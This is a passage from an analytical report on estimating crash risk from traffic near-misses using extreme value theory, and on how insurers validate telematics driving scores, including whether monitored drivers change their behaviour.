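The scale σ determines how quickly this chance falls, and the shape s determines how the tail behaves. When s is zero, the formula becomes the exponential curve e^(−y/σ). When s is negative, no encounter can come more than σ/|s| seconds closer than the threshold. When s is positive, very close encounters are more common than under the exponential curve.

Researchers fit σ and s to the near-misses, then set y equal to the threshold to get the chance that a close encounter reaches zero. Multiplying that chance by the number of close encounters in a year gives the expected number of crashes. In a variant called block maxima, researchers divide the recording into equal periods and keep only the closest encounter in each. They then use the generalised extreme value distribution, which is related and has the same shape parameter.

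### How the shape decides the answer

With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.4, y/σ is 3.75, and the crash probability per close encounter is

(1 + 3.75s)^(−1/s).

| Shape s | Crash probability per close encounter | Crashes expected in 1,000 close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 41 |
| 0 | 2.4% | 24 |
| −0.1 | 0.9% | 9 |
| −0.2 | 0.1% | 1 |
| −0.25 | 0.0015% | 0.015 |
| Below −0.27 | 0 | 0 |

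If the shape parameter is below −0.27, the closest possible encounter does not reach zero, so a crash is impossible under the model. As the shape parameter goes from 0 to −0.2, the expected number of crashes falls by a factor of 24, although the curves look similar over the range that contains most near-misses.

The shape is also hard to estimate, because only the few closest encounters carry much information about it. With 100 close encounters and a true shape of −0.1, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.09. Errors in the scale partly offset errors in the shape, but a 95% interval for the crash probability would still run from roughly 0.2% to 4%. With 1,000 encounters, it would narrow to about 0.6% to 1.5%. Both intervals assume that the generalised Pareto curve holds down to zero, where there are no near-misses to check it against.

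### The first test on real intersections

Unlike floods, crashes are frequent enough for researchers to check whether such an extrapolation was right. Songchitruksa and Tarko, who were the first to use the method on road conflicts, in work published in 2006, ran this check. In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, they filmed 12 signalised intersections in Indiana for eight hours each. They measured post-encroachment times, kept the one to three shortest from each 15-minute period, and used them to predict the number of daytime right-angle crashes over four years. They then compared the predictions with crash records from 1997 to 2000. The comparison for half of the sites appears here.

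| Site | Predicted crashes in four years | 95% interval for the prediction | Recorded crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87906 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 | 6 |
| 87909 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 | 7 |
| 97901 | 36 | 0 to 850 | 18 |
| 97903 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 | 7 |
| 97905 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 7 |
| 97911 | 0 | 0 to 253 | 4 |

At site 87909 the estimated shape was −0.05 with a standard error of 0.12, which helps explain why the interval reaches 657 although the prediction was good. The model predicted no crashes at six of the 12 sites, including four not in the table, but those six had 16 crashes in total.

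Songchitruksa and Tarko counted seven of the 12 predictions as falling within the 95% interval around the recorded number of crashes. Their published figures appear to support only five, because a prediction of zero lies outside the interval for any site that had a crash. They also report a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and recorded crashes after excluding site 97903. Including that site lowers the correlation to 0.22. Excluding both 97903 and 97901, which had by far the most crashes, gives a correlation of 0.64 across the remaining ten sites.

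The short recording was part of the problem. In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that a few weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash records. That would help a road authority that wants to know quickly whether a new junction is safe. However, the simulation drew its encounters from a known distribution, so it shows how chance error shrinks with more data but not whether real traffic follows that distribution.

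### When near-misses have mixed causes

More data would probably not have corrected the prediction of 387 crashes at site 97903, where queues often backed up through the junction and cars crept across in front of each other with very short gaps. A one-second gap between two crawling cars is much less dangerous than a one-second gap behind someone who has run a red light, but the model treats them alike. The prediction was still 387 after Songchitruksa and Tarko had removed the slowest crossings. At site 97905, it rained during the afternoon peak, and the gaps grew longer, probably because drivers took more care. The curve was therefore fitted to a wet afternoon, while the crash records covered four years of all kinds of weather.

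Extrapolation assumes that the closest near-misses and the crashes belong to one population. Suppose that 1,000 encounters a year come closer than 1.5 seconds, and that the driver is watching the road in 980 of them. Those 980 have a scale of 0.4 and a shape of −0.3, so none can end in a crash. In the other 20, the driver is looking away; five end in a crash, and the remaining 15 come anywhere between 0 and 1.5 seconds. A single curve fitted to the 995 near-misses would mostly follow the attentive drivers and predict far less than one crash a year instead of five. Recording for longer would narrow the margin of error around that prediction without correcting it.

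In their conference slides *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud fitted an extreme value distribution to radar measurements of time to collision in rear-end events from the 100-Car study. Only 29 of the 384 near-crashes had a radar signal good enough to use. The fitted distribution had a shape parameter of −0.096 and implied that about one event in 4,400 would be a crash. At that rate, the near-crashes and crashes together would be expected to include between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, but they included 14.

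That interval looks far too narrow for 29 observations, given how much depends on the shape. But even a shape of zero, with the other parameters unchanged, would imply only about 1.3 crashes, so an error in the shape is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Jonasson and colleagues point out that all but two of the crashes happened in stop-start traffic, while every near-crash with a usable radar signal happened at higher speed. The near-crashes in the fit were therefore a poor sample of the events that lead to crashes in stop-start traffic, partly because of what the radar could measure.

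The researchers also tested whether drivers' behaviour became more extreme as near-crashes came closer to a collision. They found no such link for speed or for how long drivers looked away in a three-second window. Only the length of a glance that overlapped with the start of the danger showed any sign of one. With at most 29 events, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Jonasson and Rootzén's *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014) based its finding of a severe discrepancy on extreme value methods. It concludes that the study's crashes into a vehicle ahead have little relevance for improving traffic safety, which makes sense if most were slow bumps. In that case, the near-crashes might be a better guide to dangerous rear-end collisions than the recorded crashes are, but the 100-Car data had too few serious crashes to test that.

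The slides also describe a more encouraging case from a 2.3-mile stretch of road in the United States. Researchers measured how close drivers came to leaving the road on 117 trips and predicted 12 road departures a year. The stretch averaged 1.8 crashes a year in which a vehicle had left the road. Both figures could be right, because most cars that leave the road may return to it without hitting anything, but nobody had counted the actual departures. A model's zero point has to be the harm one wants to predict, and here it was leaving the road, not crashing.

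### Later comparisons with recorded crashes

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) applied the method to simulated traffic, which would let planners test an intersection before building it. The study simulated five intersections in Leeds for five hours each, using a model of driver behaviour trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. For one intersection, the fit was close to the example above, with a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a scale of 0.42 and a shape of −0.33. That fit therefore predicted no crashes, but police had recorded two there in three years.

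The result also depended on how the five hours were combined. At another intersection, which had one recorded crash a year, fitting each hour separately and averaging the predictions gave 1.79 crashes a year, while fitting all five hours together gave 0.01.

With averaging, the predictions for all five intersections fell within the 95% intervals around the recorded rates. This is a weak test because the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have passed. The formula as printed in the paper also scales up the crash probability of a single close encounter to a full year without multiplying by the number of close encounters. If Liu and colleagues calculated the predictions that way, the agreement is partly luck.

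Counting the crashes in the simulation directly gave none at some intersections and implied 47,304 a year at another. The model had learned from data with plenty of near-misses but hardly any crashes, so it could imitate near-misses without imitating crashes.

*A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the estimated crash rate depends on the choice of tail model. The researchers filmed a crossing in Athens for four hours and fitted four tail models to the same encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. The estimates ranged elevenfold, from 0.17 to 1.9 crashes a year. Two almost exactly matched the recorded rate of 0.571, but the researchers had calibrated the estimates to an expected number of crashes. One estimate has the same value and confidence interval as the recorded rate, so the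 match is probably a product of the calibration and is less informative than the range.

The choice of closeness measure also matters. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (Niu, Sayed and colleagues, 2024) found that whether block maxima or a threshold worked better at four Canadian intersections depended on the measure. A threshold that varied with conditions gave more accurate crash estimates than a fixed one. *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory*, a review by Ali, Haque and Mannering (2023), lists the choice of measure, the sampling of extremes and the sample size needed among the field's open problems.

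Some researchers avoid predicting a number of crashes. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) covers 4,189 lane changes on 29 stretches of motorway. Its crash estimates varied so much that it recommends using return levels instead. A return level is how close a near-miss must be to be exceeded only once, on average, in a given period. Researchers can use return levels to rank places by danger without predicting how many crashes each will have. At the 12 Indiana intersections, four-year return levels had a correlation of 0.63 with recorded crashes, compared with 0.22 for the predicted numbers of crashes.

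### Fitting many sites together

Hierarchical models try to make estimates of the shape more stable by combining data from several sites. Zheng, Sayed and Essa's *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of the non-stationary traffic conflict extremes for crash estimation* describes a model with three layers. The bottom layer is an extreme value distribution for the closest encounters at each site. The middle layer relates the parameters of that distribution to conditions such as traffic volume and lets them vary between sites. The top layer sets out what the researchers assume about the parameters before seeing the data. As in credibility theory, the estimate for a site with few encounters draws on data from the other sites.

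Recorded crashes give this approach some support. In *Validating the Bayesian hierarchical extreme value model for traffic conflict-based crash estimation*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that hierarchical models estimated crashes on 11 stretches of motorway in China more accurately and more precisely than separate models for each stretch. Separate models can be very unstable, though, so outperforming them is a modest standard.

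Other recent studies had no crashes to compare their estimates with. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars at six locations in three US cities. Their hierarchical model fitted the near-misses better than simpler ones did, but they acknowledge that, without crash data, they had to check it against near-misses. The estimated shape also varied widely between models. For the two Phoenix sites, it was −0.55 in the simplest model and 0.02 in one that accounted for the vehicles' speed and acceleration. In the example above, a change half that size is the difference between an estimate of 24 crashes and an estimate of none.

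*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) modelled 28 sites along a road in Miami. It included close approaches to kerbs and central reservations, which makes its data more relevant to the single-vehicle crashes that most near-crash data underrepresent. On near-misses held back from the fitting, the model scored between 0.75 and 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper reports that checking the model against individual crash records was not feasible. The held-back test checks the curve only where there are data, but the crash estimate depends on extending the curve beyond them.

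An insurer applying the method to drivers would face further difficulties. A phone's accelerometer measures how hard a car brakes, not how close it comes to another vehicle, so no reading corresponds to a crash. A car with radar can measure closeness, but a single driver may have too few very close encounters to estimate the shape of their distribution. Pooling many drivers would provide enough encounters, but would mix people who follow too closely and react quickly with people who seldom get into danger and react late.

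## How can a score be tested when crashes are rare?

The direct way to test a driving score is to compare its predictions with claims not used to build it. Actuaries have several standard measures for this, but a shortage of claims limits what any of them can show.

### Ranking and calibration

To make a lift chart, the insurer takes drivers whose data it did not use to fit the model and sorts them by predicted claim rate. It divides them into bands with equal exposure and plots each band's actual claim rate beside the predicted one. If the actual rates climb steeply from the lowest band to the highest, the score has lift. If the actual and predicted rates agree within each band, the score is also well calibrated.

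A score can be well calibrated but have no lift, or the reverse. A score that predicted 0.05 claims a year for everybody would be perfectly calibrated in a portfolio with that average, but it would have no lift. A score that doubled every driver's true claim rate would rank drivers perfectly but make every premium far too high. Checking calibration by band can also miss errors that cancel out. If a score is too high for city drivers and too low for country drivers, a band that contains both may still match its prediction, so testing for unequal treatment requires checking each group separately.

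A company could quote different lifts for the same score, depending on how wide it makes the bands. Suppose a score's predictions are accurate and follow a lognormal distribution, and the riskier half of drivers has 1.5 times the claim rate of the safer half. The riskiest tenth then has 2.4 times the rate of the safest tenth, and the riskiest twentieth 2.8 times that of the safest twentieth.

The Gini index summarizes the ranking in one number. The insurer sorts drivers from lowest to highest predicted claim rate and plots their cumulative share of claims against their cumulative share of exposure, which gives a Lorenz curve. A useless score produces a straight diagonal, and the index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. If a score only splits drivers into two halves, and the riskier half has 1.5 times the claim rate of the safer half, the safer half has 40% of the claims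 and the index is 0.10.

Doubling every prediction leaves the Gini index unchanged, so the index cannot test calibration. Its highest possible value also depends on how much drivers differ. If drivers' true relative rates follow a gamma distribution with the variance of 0.29 estimated from the Canadian data, even a score that predicted every rate exactly would have a Gini index of only about 0.29.

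Poisson deviance depends on both ranking and calibration. For actual claims y and predicted claims μ, it is

D = 2 × Σ [y × ln(y/μ) − (y − μ)],

where the logarithmic term is zero for a driver without claims. A driver with a prediction of 0.05 adds 0.10 to the total after a year without a claim and 4.1 after a year with one. Lower totals are better, but the total does not show where a model goes wrong.

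A double lift chart compares a new score with the existing price. For each driver, the insurer divides the new prediction by the one behind the current price. It then sorts drivers by this ratio and plots actual claims beside both predictions. The predictions differ most at the ends of the chart, where actual claims show which was closer. But the chart cannot show why the new model did better. In the later study by Duval and colleagues, for example, more than half of the improvement from adding both a neural network and telematics came from the neural network alone. A fair test of telematics must use the same method and the same years of data for both models.

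All these measures are more convincing when calculated on data from after the period used to fit the score. Holding back a random sample of drivers shows whether a score works for other people in the same years, but an insurer sets prices for next year. In its guidance for US state regulators, NAIC (2025) warns that a winter storm can distort both the data used to fit a model and the data used to test it. It adds that results may shift for good reasons, such as new car technology that reduces claims. Testing on one later year covers only that year's conditions. It also cannot show how drivers will behave once they know that the score affects their premium, if they did not know this when the data were collected.

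### How many claims a test needs

The simplest test divides drivers into two halves by score, with equal exposure in each. If the score is useless, a claim is equally likely to come from either half. If the riskier half has 1.5 times the claim rate, it produces 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of the claims. The number of claims needed to detect this difference with 80% power at the 5% level is

N = (1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √0.24)² / 0.10² ≈ 194.

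Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.10 is the difference between 60% and 50%. At 0.05 claims a year, it takes about 4,000 driver-years to accumulate 194 claims. Detecting a smaller difference requires far more driver-years.

| Claim rate in the riskier half, relative to the safer half | Claims needed | Driver-years at 0.05 claims a year |
|---|---|---|
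| 2.0 times | 70 | 1,400 |
| 1.5 times | 194 | 3,900 |
| 1.2 times | 950 | 19,000 |
| 1.1 times | 3,500 | 69,000 |

This test shows only that the score ranks drivers better than chance. A lift chart with 20 bands needs more data, because 200 claims would leave about ten per band, and the standard error of each band's claim rate would be about a third of the rate. Reducing that to a tenth would take 100 claims per band, or 40,000 driver-years in total. If one claim in fifty involves a severe injury, even the two-way test would need about 200,000 driver-years to detect a ratio of 1.5 in severe claims.

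An insurer can test a group's rate in this way, but not one driver's. To show with the same power that a particular driver has 1.5 times the average rate, it would have to observe that driver for over 700 years, long enough for an average driver to have 36 claims. The insurer can therefore check whether customers with low scores claim more often than customers with high ones, but not whether a particular customer's low score was right.

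### What 181 claims can show

The CSAA study, *Nightly Automobile Claims Prediction from Telematics-Derived Features*, covers 3.35 million journeys but only 181 claims, slightly fewer than the simple test needs to detect a ratio of 1.5. The researchers tried to predict which drivers would have a claim, and which journeys would come immediately before one, so that an insurer could warn the driver. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For drivers, this is the chance that the model ranks a random driver with a claim above a random driver without one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

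| Predicted outcome | Data used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Driver has a claim | Amount of driving | 0.70 ± 0.12 |
| Driver has a claim | Behaviour scores | No higher than 0.60 |
| Driver has a claim | Both | 0.70 ± 0.11 |
| Next journey has a claim | Journey data | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
| Next journey has a claim | Journey and driver models combined | 0.62 ± 0.05 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across ten test groups, each with about 18 claims. The researchers kept all of a driver's journeys in the same group, so the model could not score well by recognising drivers from its training data. Adding behaviour scores to a model that already included the amount of driving did not measurably improve the ranking. The study left out age and other ordinary rating factors, so it cannot show what the scores would add to a pricing model that already uses them.

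Even the 0.70 may be too favourable. The outcome was a claim on any recorded journey, and the measures of driving included the total number of journeys. Someone recorded for two years would usually have made more journeys, and had more opportunities for a claim, than someone recorded for two months, even if both drove equally safely. Another input was the number of days since the phone last sent a signal to the data company. If people stop using the app after a crash, that number is partly a result of the crash. Recording everyone for the same period and counting only claims from after that period would avoid both problems.

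The AUROC of 0.62 for journeys is of little use for warnings about such a rare event, though the researchers call it surprisingly high. If the model's outputs follow bell curves, the riskiest tenth of journeys would include about 20% of those that precede a claim. Warning drivers on that tenth would mean 335,000 warnings, of which only 36, or about one in 9,000, would come just before a claim.

### When the outcome is not a crash

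Some researchers predict near-misses instead, because claims are scarce. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* covers 354 commercial drivers in Ireland, who drove 8.1 million km in a year. That is about 270 driver-years, which would produce only about 13 claims at a rate of 0.05 per driver-year. The dataset includes past at-fault claims, but the study tested its models on weekly counts of events such as harsh braking, serious speeding and lane departures. Predicting these counts well could help a fleet manager choose whom to coach, but it does not show that the model predicts crashes.

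The choice of measure also changed which model looked better in this study. On the data used for fitting, the most elaborate model fitted the total number of near-misses far better than an ordinary Poisson regression did. On drivers held back for testing, its average deviance was also lower, at 32 compared with 107. But its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was higher, at 300 events a week compared with 143. It was also worse at predicting which weeks would have no events.

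Claims are an imperfect record of crashes. They can include theft, hail or damage to a parked car, and they can omit small crashes that customers pay for themselves to avoid losing a discount. Suppose half of all claims have nothing to do with how the customer drives, and the riskier half of drivers has twice as many driving-related claims as the safer half. The riskier half then has only 1.4 times as many claims overall, and detecting that difference takes about 5,600 driver-years. Counting only driving-related claims reduces this to about 2,700, even though it discards half the claims. The CSAA paper does not separate at-fault claims from others. The Belgian and Spanish near-miss studies used only at-fault claims, but the Spanish claims came before the recorded driving.

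### Who is recorded, and by whose definitions

The Irish fleet drivers received feedback on their driving and attended coaching every quarter, so the results may not apply to people who drive unsupervised. Private customers usually choose whether to accept a tracker. If careful drivers are more willing to accept one, a score can pass every test on volunteers and still be wrong for everyone else. Qi and colleagues found that 12 of 16 recent papers on driver risk did not describe their drivers' demographics. The other four mostly covered people under 40.

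Definitions of events also vary. Tesla counts braking above 0.3 g as hard, while the Irish study used a threshold of about 0.6 g and the Belgian study 0.8 g, so testing one definition gives little evidence about the others. Many definitions are secret. In the CSAA study, a data company called The Floow calculated the scores for smoothness, distraction, fatigue and speed, and the researchers name these black-box scores as part of their most important limitation. Outsiders don't need to know the formula to test whether such a score predicts claims, but if the company changes the formula, they cannot tell whether the old result still holds.

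### One synthetic dataset, many papers

Insurers rarely share claims data, so many researchers use the same public substitute. *Synthetic Dataset Generation of Driver Telematics* (So, Boucher and Valdez, 2021) introduced this set of 100,000 artificial policies, which resemble a real insurer's portfolio. Each policy's characteristics came from picking a point between a real record and a similar one. One neural network, trained on the real data, produced the number of claims from those characteristics. Another used that number as an input to produce the total cost. In a check by So and colleagues, regressions on the real and synthetic data gave similar results. They also suggest that overfitting, normally a fault, might help the networks imitate the original portfolio.

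Good results on these data are a poor guide to how well anyone can predict real claims, because a model may succeed by learning the networks that produced the data. He and Mintz (2026), in *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data*, report 98.1% accuracy in predicting which of 15,000 synthetic drivers had a claim. Since 95.7% had none, predicting "no claim" for everyone would be almost as accurate. More strikingly, 430 of the 499 drivers the model flagged (86%) did have a claim.

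Real drivers are very unlikely to be so predictable. For 86% of a group to have at least one claim in a year, its members would need to average about two claims each, 45 times the overall rate. Suppose instead that true relative rates vary widely, following a gamma distribution with a variance of 1. If someone knew every rate exactly and picked the riskiest 3.3% of drivers, the same share as the model flagged, only about 18% of them would have a claim. The model also explained 69% of the variation in claim amounts, although real claim costs are usually harder to predict than claim numbers.

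He and Mintz then used these predictions to simulate a discount scheme, which reduced the insurer's simulated annual loss by 23%. They assumed that discounts make people drive more safely and assigned each driver's sensitivity to discounts at random. The simulation can show how to divide a budget if those assumptions hold, but it is not evidence that discounts reduce claims.

*From Explaining to Enabling* and *Joint Distributional Copula Regression for Insurance Claim Frequency and Severity via Boosting* use the same dataset. The second paper's abstract refers to "real data", and the paper finds that claim frequency and average cost are positively related for some customers and negatively for others. The simulator may have produced this pattern, because it used the number of claims to calculate the cost. If three papers reached similar conclusions from this dataset, they would not independently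 confirm one another.

### What insurers have to show regulators

US insurers file their rating plans with state regulators, who decide whether the evidence is good enough. NAIC's draft manual lists what NAIC staff need when they help a state review a model. For regression and tree-based models, the essential items include charts comparing predicted and actual results in at least 20 bands, based on data not used to fit the model. Insurers must provide these charts for the state and for the whole country, along with a Lorenz curve, a Gini value and an explanation of how they tested the model's stability. A double lift chart is only "sometimes needed". NAIC later circulated a revised checklist, so these details may have changed.

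The checklist for neural networks calls for a table of correct and incorrect classifications, with accuracy and related measures, but not for lift charts or a Gini value. These measures suit a model that recognises damaged roofs in photographs, one of the checklist's examples. But a claims model can have high accuracy simply because most people do not claim.

The manual also includes a white paper from 2021, which suggests that regulators question variables with p-values above 5% and ask how many variables the insurer tried. If an insurer tested 1,000 similar variables and kept the one with the lowest p-value, a p-value of 0.001 is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce about one result that extreme. This matters for telematics, where a modeller can create hundreds of measures from the same trips. The white paper also calls for a rational explanation of why each variable should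 affect risk. NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, objected that a draft would require insurers to show causation. The adopted text says proving causation is neither practical nor expected.

The white paper acknowledges that regulators reviewing a telematics model may be unable to reproduce a customer's score, because they can readily obtain the model's output but not its input data. The paper is non-binding guidance, and NAIC staff do not recommend whether a state should accept a model. Staff reports are confidential, so even a thorough review does not give customers or researchers a public test of a commercial score. Mondaq (2026) reports that in March 2026 an NAIC working group was discussing a register of outside data and model vendors, which would give regulators timely access to information about the vendors' products.

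The CSAA study is partly a public test of a commercial product, since it compared The Floow's scores with claims. University researchers took part, but CSAA paid for the work and employed two of the authors. Behaviour scores alone achieved an AUROC no higher than 0.60, a much weaker result than the differences some published formulas imply. Tesla's formula, for example, implies a 6.3-fold difference in collision frequency between scores of zero and 100. Tesla has not published actual collision rates by score, though it appears to have enough data to do so. Its formula implies at least 8,700 collisions, which would give each of 20 score bands about 435, enough to measure the band's collision rate with a standard error of about 5%.

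## Do drivers change when they are watched, and can they game the score?

Drivers who accept monitoring tend to have fewer claims than an insurer would expect from their age, car and record. Safer people may be more likely to volunteer, or people may drive more carefully while a device is recording them. They may also learn to raise their scores without becoming any safer or reducing their claims. The score looks good in all three cases, so an insurer has to compare claims during and after monitoring with those of similar unmonitored customers.

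| Explanation | Claims while monitored | Claims afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safer people volunteer | Lower | Still lower |
| People drive better while watched | Lower | Back to normal, unless a habit forms |
| People only satisfy the measure | No lower | No lower |

### A million drivers and a temporary device

Jin and Vasserman (*Buying Data from Consumers*, 2021) had enough claims to make this comparison. A large US insurer gave them data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. They used only policies with one driver and one car, and counted liability claims, which arise when the customer is at least partly at fault in a crash with someone else. Customers are less able to leave these claims unreported, because someone else wants compensation. The average driver had about one liability claim in ten years.

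The insurer offered monitoring only to new customers, during their first six-month policy. Those who accepted received an average discount of 4.6% and installed a plug-in device, which typically had to record 100 to 150 days of driving. It tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and beeped when the driver did something that counted against them. The insurer told customers which habits mattered but not how it used them to calculate the discount at renewal. That discount averaged about 7%, and customers kept it in later policies without further monitoring. Between 10% and 20% of new customers completed the programme, depending on the state and year.

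To separate behaviour from selection, Jin and Vasserman used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how the same drivers' claims changed when monitoring ended, and subtracted the change among unmonitored customers over the same periods:

effect of monitoring = (monitored drivers' claims during − after) − (unmonitored drivers' claims in the first period − after).

Constant differences between volunteers and other customers cancel out, as do trends that affect everyone. The main calculation covers about 756,000 drivers who stayed with the insurer for at least 18 months.

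Drivers who volunteered to be monitored had 0.009 fewer claims per six months during monitoring than afterwards, a difference of 23%. The device was in the car for only 142 days on average, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months of monitoring would lower claims by about 30%. They therefore report that volunteers became 30% safer while monitored. In later periods, when nobody was monitored, claims by volunteers and other drivers moved in parallel, which supports the method.

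In the first period, monitored drivers had 0.014 fewer claims than unmonitored drivers with the same rating factors. Better driving under observation explains 0.009 of this difference (64%). The remaining 0.005 comes from selection, and a gap of about that size persisted after the device was removed. If drivers had only learned to avoid the beeps, their liability claims would not have fallen, so much of the improvement must have been real.

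But the insurer had no claims data from before these people became customers, so the 30% describes how much claims rose when monitoring ended. Jin and Vasserman interpret that rise as a return to normal. The estimate is too low if some drivers kept better habits afterwards, and too high if some drove worse than they had before monitoring. They also warn that people who declined monitoring may be less able to change, so the effect on the whole population would probably be smaller.

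### Does the score predict later claims?

In the six months after monitoring, drivers who had completed it had 22% fewer claims than unmonitored customers. The best-scoring fifth had 60% fewer and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more, so the worst fifth had 3.5 times the claim rate of the best. Some of that difference may reflect age and other factors already in the price. After allowing for those factors, a driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims. Also allowing for the driver's earlier claims hardly changed this figure.

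This is much stronger evidence for a driving score than the small studies of claims, because it comes from a large portfolio and covers a period after the drivers were scored. If risk varied as much among these drivers as among the Canadian vehicles Duval and colleagues studied, the score would explain roughly 30% of the variance that ordinary factors miss. That is somewhat more than the 23% ceiling for near-claims in the Belgian data, though the US score also includes mileage, which the Belgian study treated separately.

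### Why a short trial can misstate risk

If monitoring made everyone brake hard 30% less often, an insurer could divide each driver's count by 0.7 to recover the normal rate, and the ranking of drivers would not change. Correcting the counts is harder if some drivers change more than others.

*The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a year-long randomised experiment run by an insurer and a large Asian car rental firm. Drivers reduced harsh driving when monitored, and those who normally drove more dangerously reduced it more. Suppose one driver normally brakes hard twice per 100 km and cuts this by 10% when monitored, while another normally does so four times and cuts it by 55%. Both then record 1.8 hard brakes per 100 km. An insurer that corrected for an average reduction of 30% would estimate a normal rate of 2.6 for both, which is too high for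 the first driver and much too low for the second.

Even if an insurer knows that monitoring changes behaviour, ignoring how that change varies with normal driving can more than double the share of drivers it misclassifies, according to the study's abstract. The trial data would then classify customers less well than their ordinary profiles do. Lee, Li and Liu suggest running a pilot study first to estimate this relationship. In Jin and Vasserman's data, the score still predicted later claims, so temporary good behaviour did not erase the differences between drivers. It may still have made the score less accurate than a record of their normal driving.

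After the device was turned off in the rental experiment, most drivers kept part of their improvement, but some drove more dangerously than before. Lee, Li and Liu attribute the lasting improvement to habit and call the worsening a crowd-out effect, a term economists use when an outside incentive displaces a person's own motivation. For the drivers who got worse, a good score during the trial would be especially misleading.

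### Which habits improve?

Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, followed driving week by week in a similar US programme. Of 135,540 new customers, 40,527 chose monitoring for up to 26 weeks, with a permanent discount of up to 25% and no risk of a surcharge. They were on average nine years younger than the customers who declined and had worse scores on the insurer's ordinary risk measure. This is compatible with Jin and Vasserman's findings, because volunteers can be riskier than other customers overall and still safer than their rating factors predict.

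The average driving score rose from 62.1 in the first week to 67.9 in the last. About a third of this increase came from lower-scoring drivers leaving, since those who stayed for all 26 weeks had averaged 63.9 in their first week. Soleymanian and colleagues removed the effect of departures by comparing each driver with their own first week, and found a rise of 4.6 points. More than half of that rise came by the second week, and scores changed little after the eleventh. They had no data from before monitoring, so these figures leave out any improvement that began on the first day.

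Hard braking fell, but the size of the drop is unclear. The working paper's abstract and the journal version, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), both give a reduction of 21%. But the working paper's main model shows 0.61 fewer hard brakes a day by the last week. The paper's figures for the first week range from about 4 to 5.5 a day, so the reduction would be 11% to 15%.

Drivers did not reduce their mileage, and those under 35 drove almost a mile a day more by the end. Soleymanian and colleagues suggest that braking more gently takes less effort than driving less, since people still have to get to work. Insurers should therefore not expect monitoring to change every part of a score equally, even if each part counts towards the discount.

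Young drivers improved most. In the first week, drivers under 35 had an average score of 61.8, compared with 65.7 for those over 65. By week 26, the model's estimates were 70.3 for the younger group and 66.4 for the older. The study does not show whether the young drivers' crash risk fell by a similar amount. Scores also improved more in states with "no-fault" insurance, where premiums are usually higher, so a percentage discount is worth more. This suggests that drivers responded to money as well as feedback, though those states may differ in other ways.

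### Randomised trials of feedback and payments

Randomised trials avoid the problem that volunteers differ from other customers, because chance decides which volunteers receive feedback or money. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 2,020 customers in Snapshot, the usage-based programme of the US insurer Progressive. The app measured handheld phone use, but Progressive did not yet use it to set these customers' prices. Half of the customers held their phones for more than 216 seconds per hour of driving.

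The researchers compared five schemes with a control group for seven weeks. The feedback was a weekly message comparing the driver's phone use with that of similar customers. In the schemes with weekly payments, the app told drivers to expect the money and then showed them how much they had lost by using their phones.

| Scheme | Change during the trial, seconds per hour (95% interval) | Change afterwards (95% interval) |
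|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | −22 (−51 to 6) | +14 (−23 to 51) |
| Up to $50 at the end | −18 (−46 to 10) | −1 (−36 to 34) |
| Up to $50 at the end, with feedback | −38 (−69 to −8) | −11 (−46 to 23) |
| Up to $7.15 a week, with feedback | −56 (−87 to −26) | −10 (−44 to 23) |
| Up to $14.29 a week, with feedback | −42 (−72 to −13) | −12 (−45 to 22) |

Only the three combined schemes reduced phone use by a statistically significant amount, 15 to 21%. Doubling the payment did not help. None of the effects remained significant in the follow-up, which lasted about 40 days on average. The intervals are wide enough to allow for some lasting benefit, but in the most successful scheme even the favourable end of the interval (−44) is a smaller reduction than the one during the trial (−56).

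None of the schemes changed hard braking or hard acceleration, even among drivers who put down their phones, so a programme that rewards one habit may improve only that habit. The heaviest quarter of phone users did not respond, and the biggest reductions in phone use came from the quarter just below them. *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety*, a study of speeding during incentive challenges, likewise found clear improvement among average-risk drivers but only partial improvement among high-risk ones. In the rental experiment, however, the riskiest drivers changed most, so an insurer can't apply one programme's correction to another.

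A later trial was more successful at making the change last. *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving* (2024) involved 1,653 Snapshot customers who held their phones for at least two minutes per hour. Otto (2024), writing for Penn Medicine, where the research team works, reports that phone use fell by up to 28% when drivers earned points and competed on a weekly leaderboard, and that the reduction lasted after the games ended. The effect of payments can also wear off for other habits. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch experiment by Bolderdijk and co-authors in which young drivers sped less while they were paid to, and sped more again when the payments stopped.

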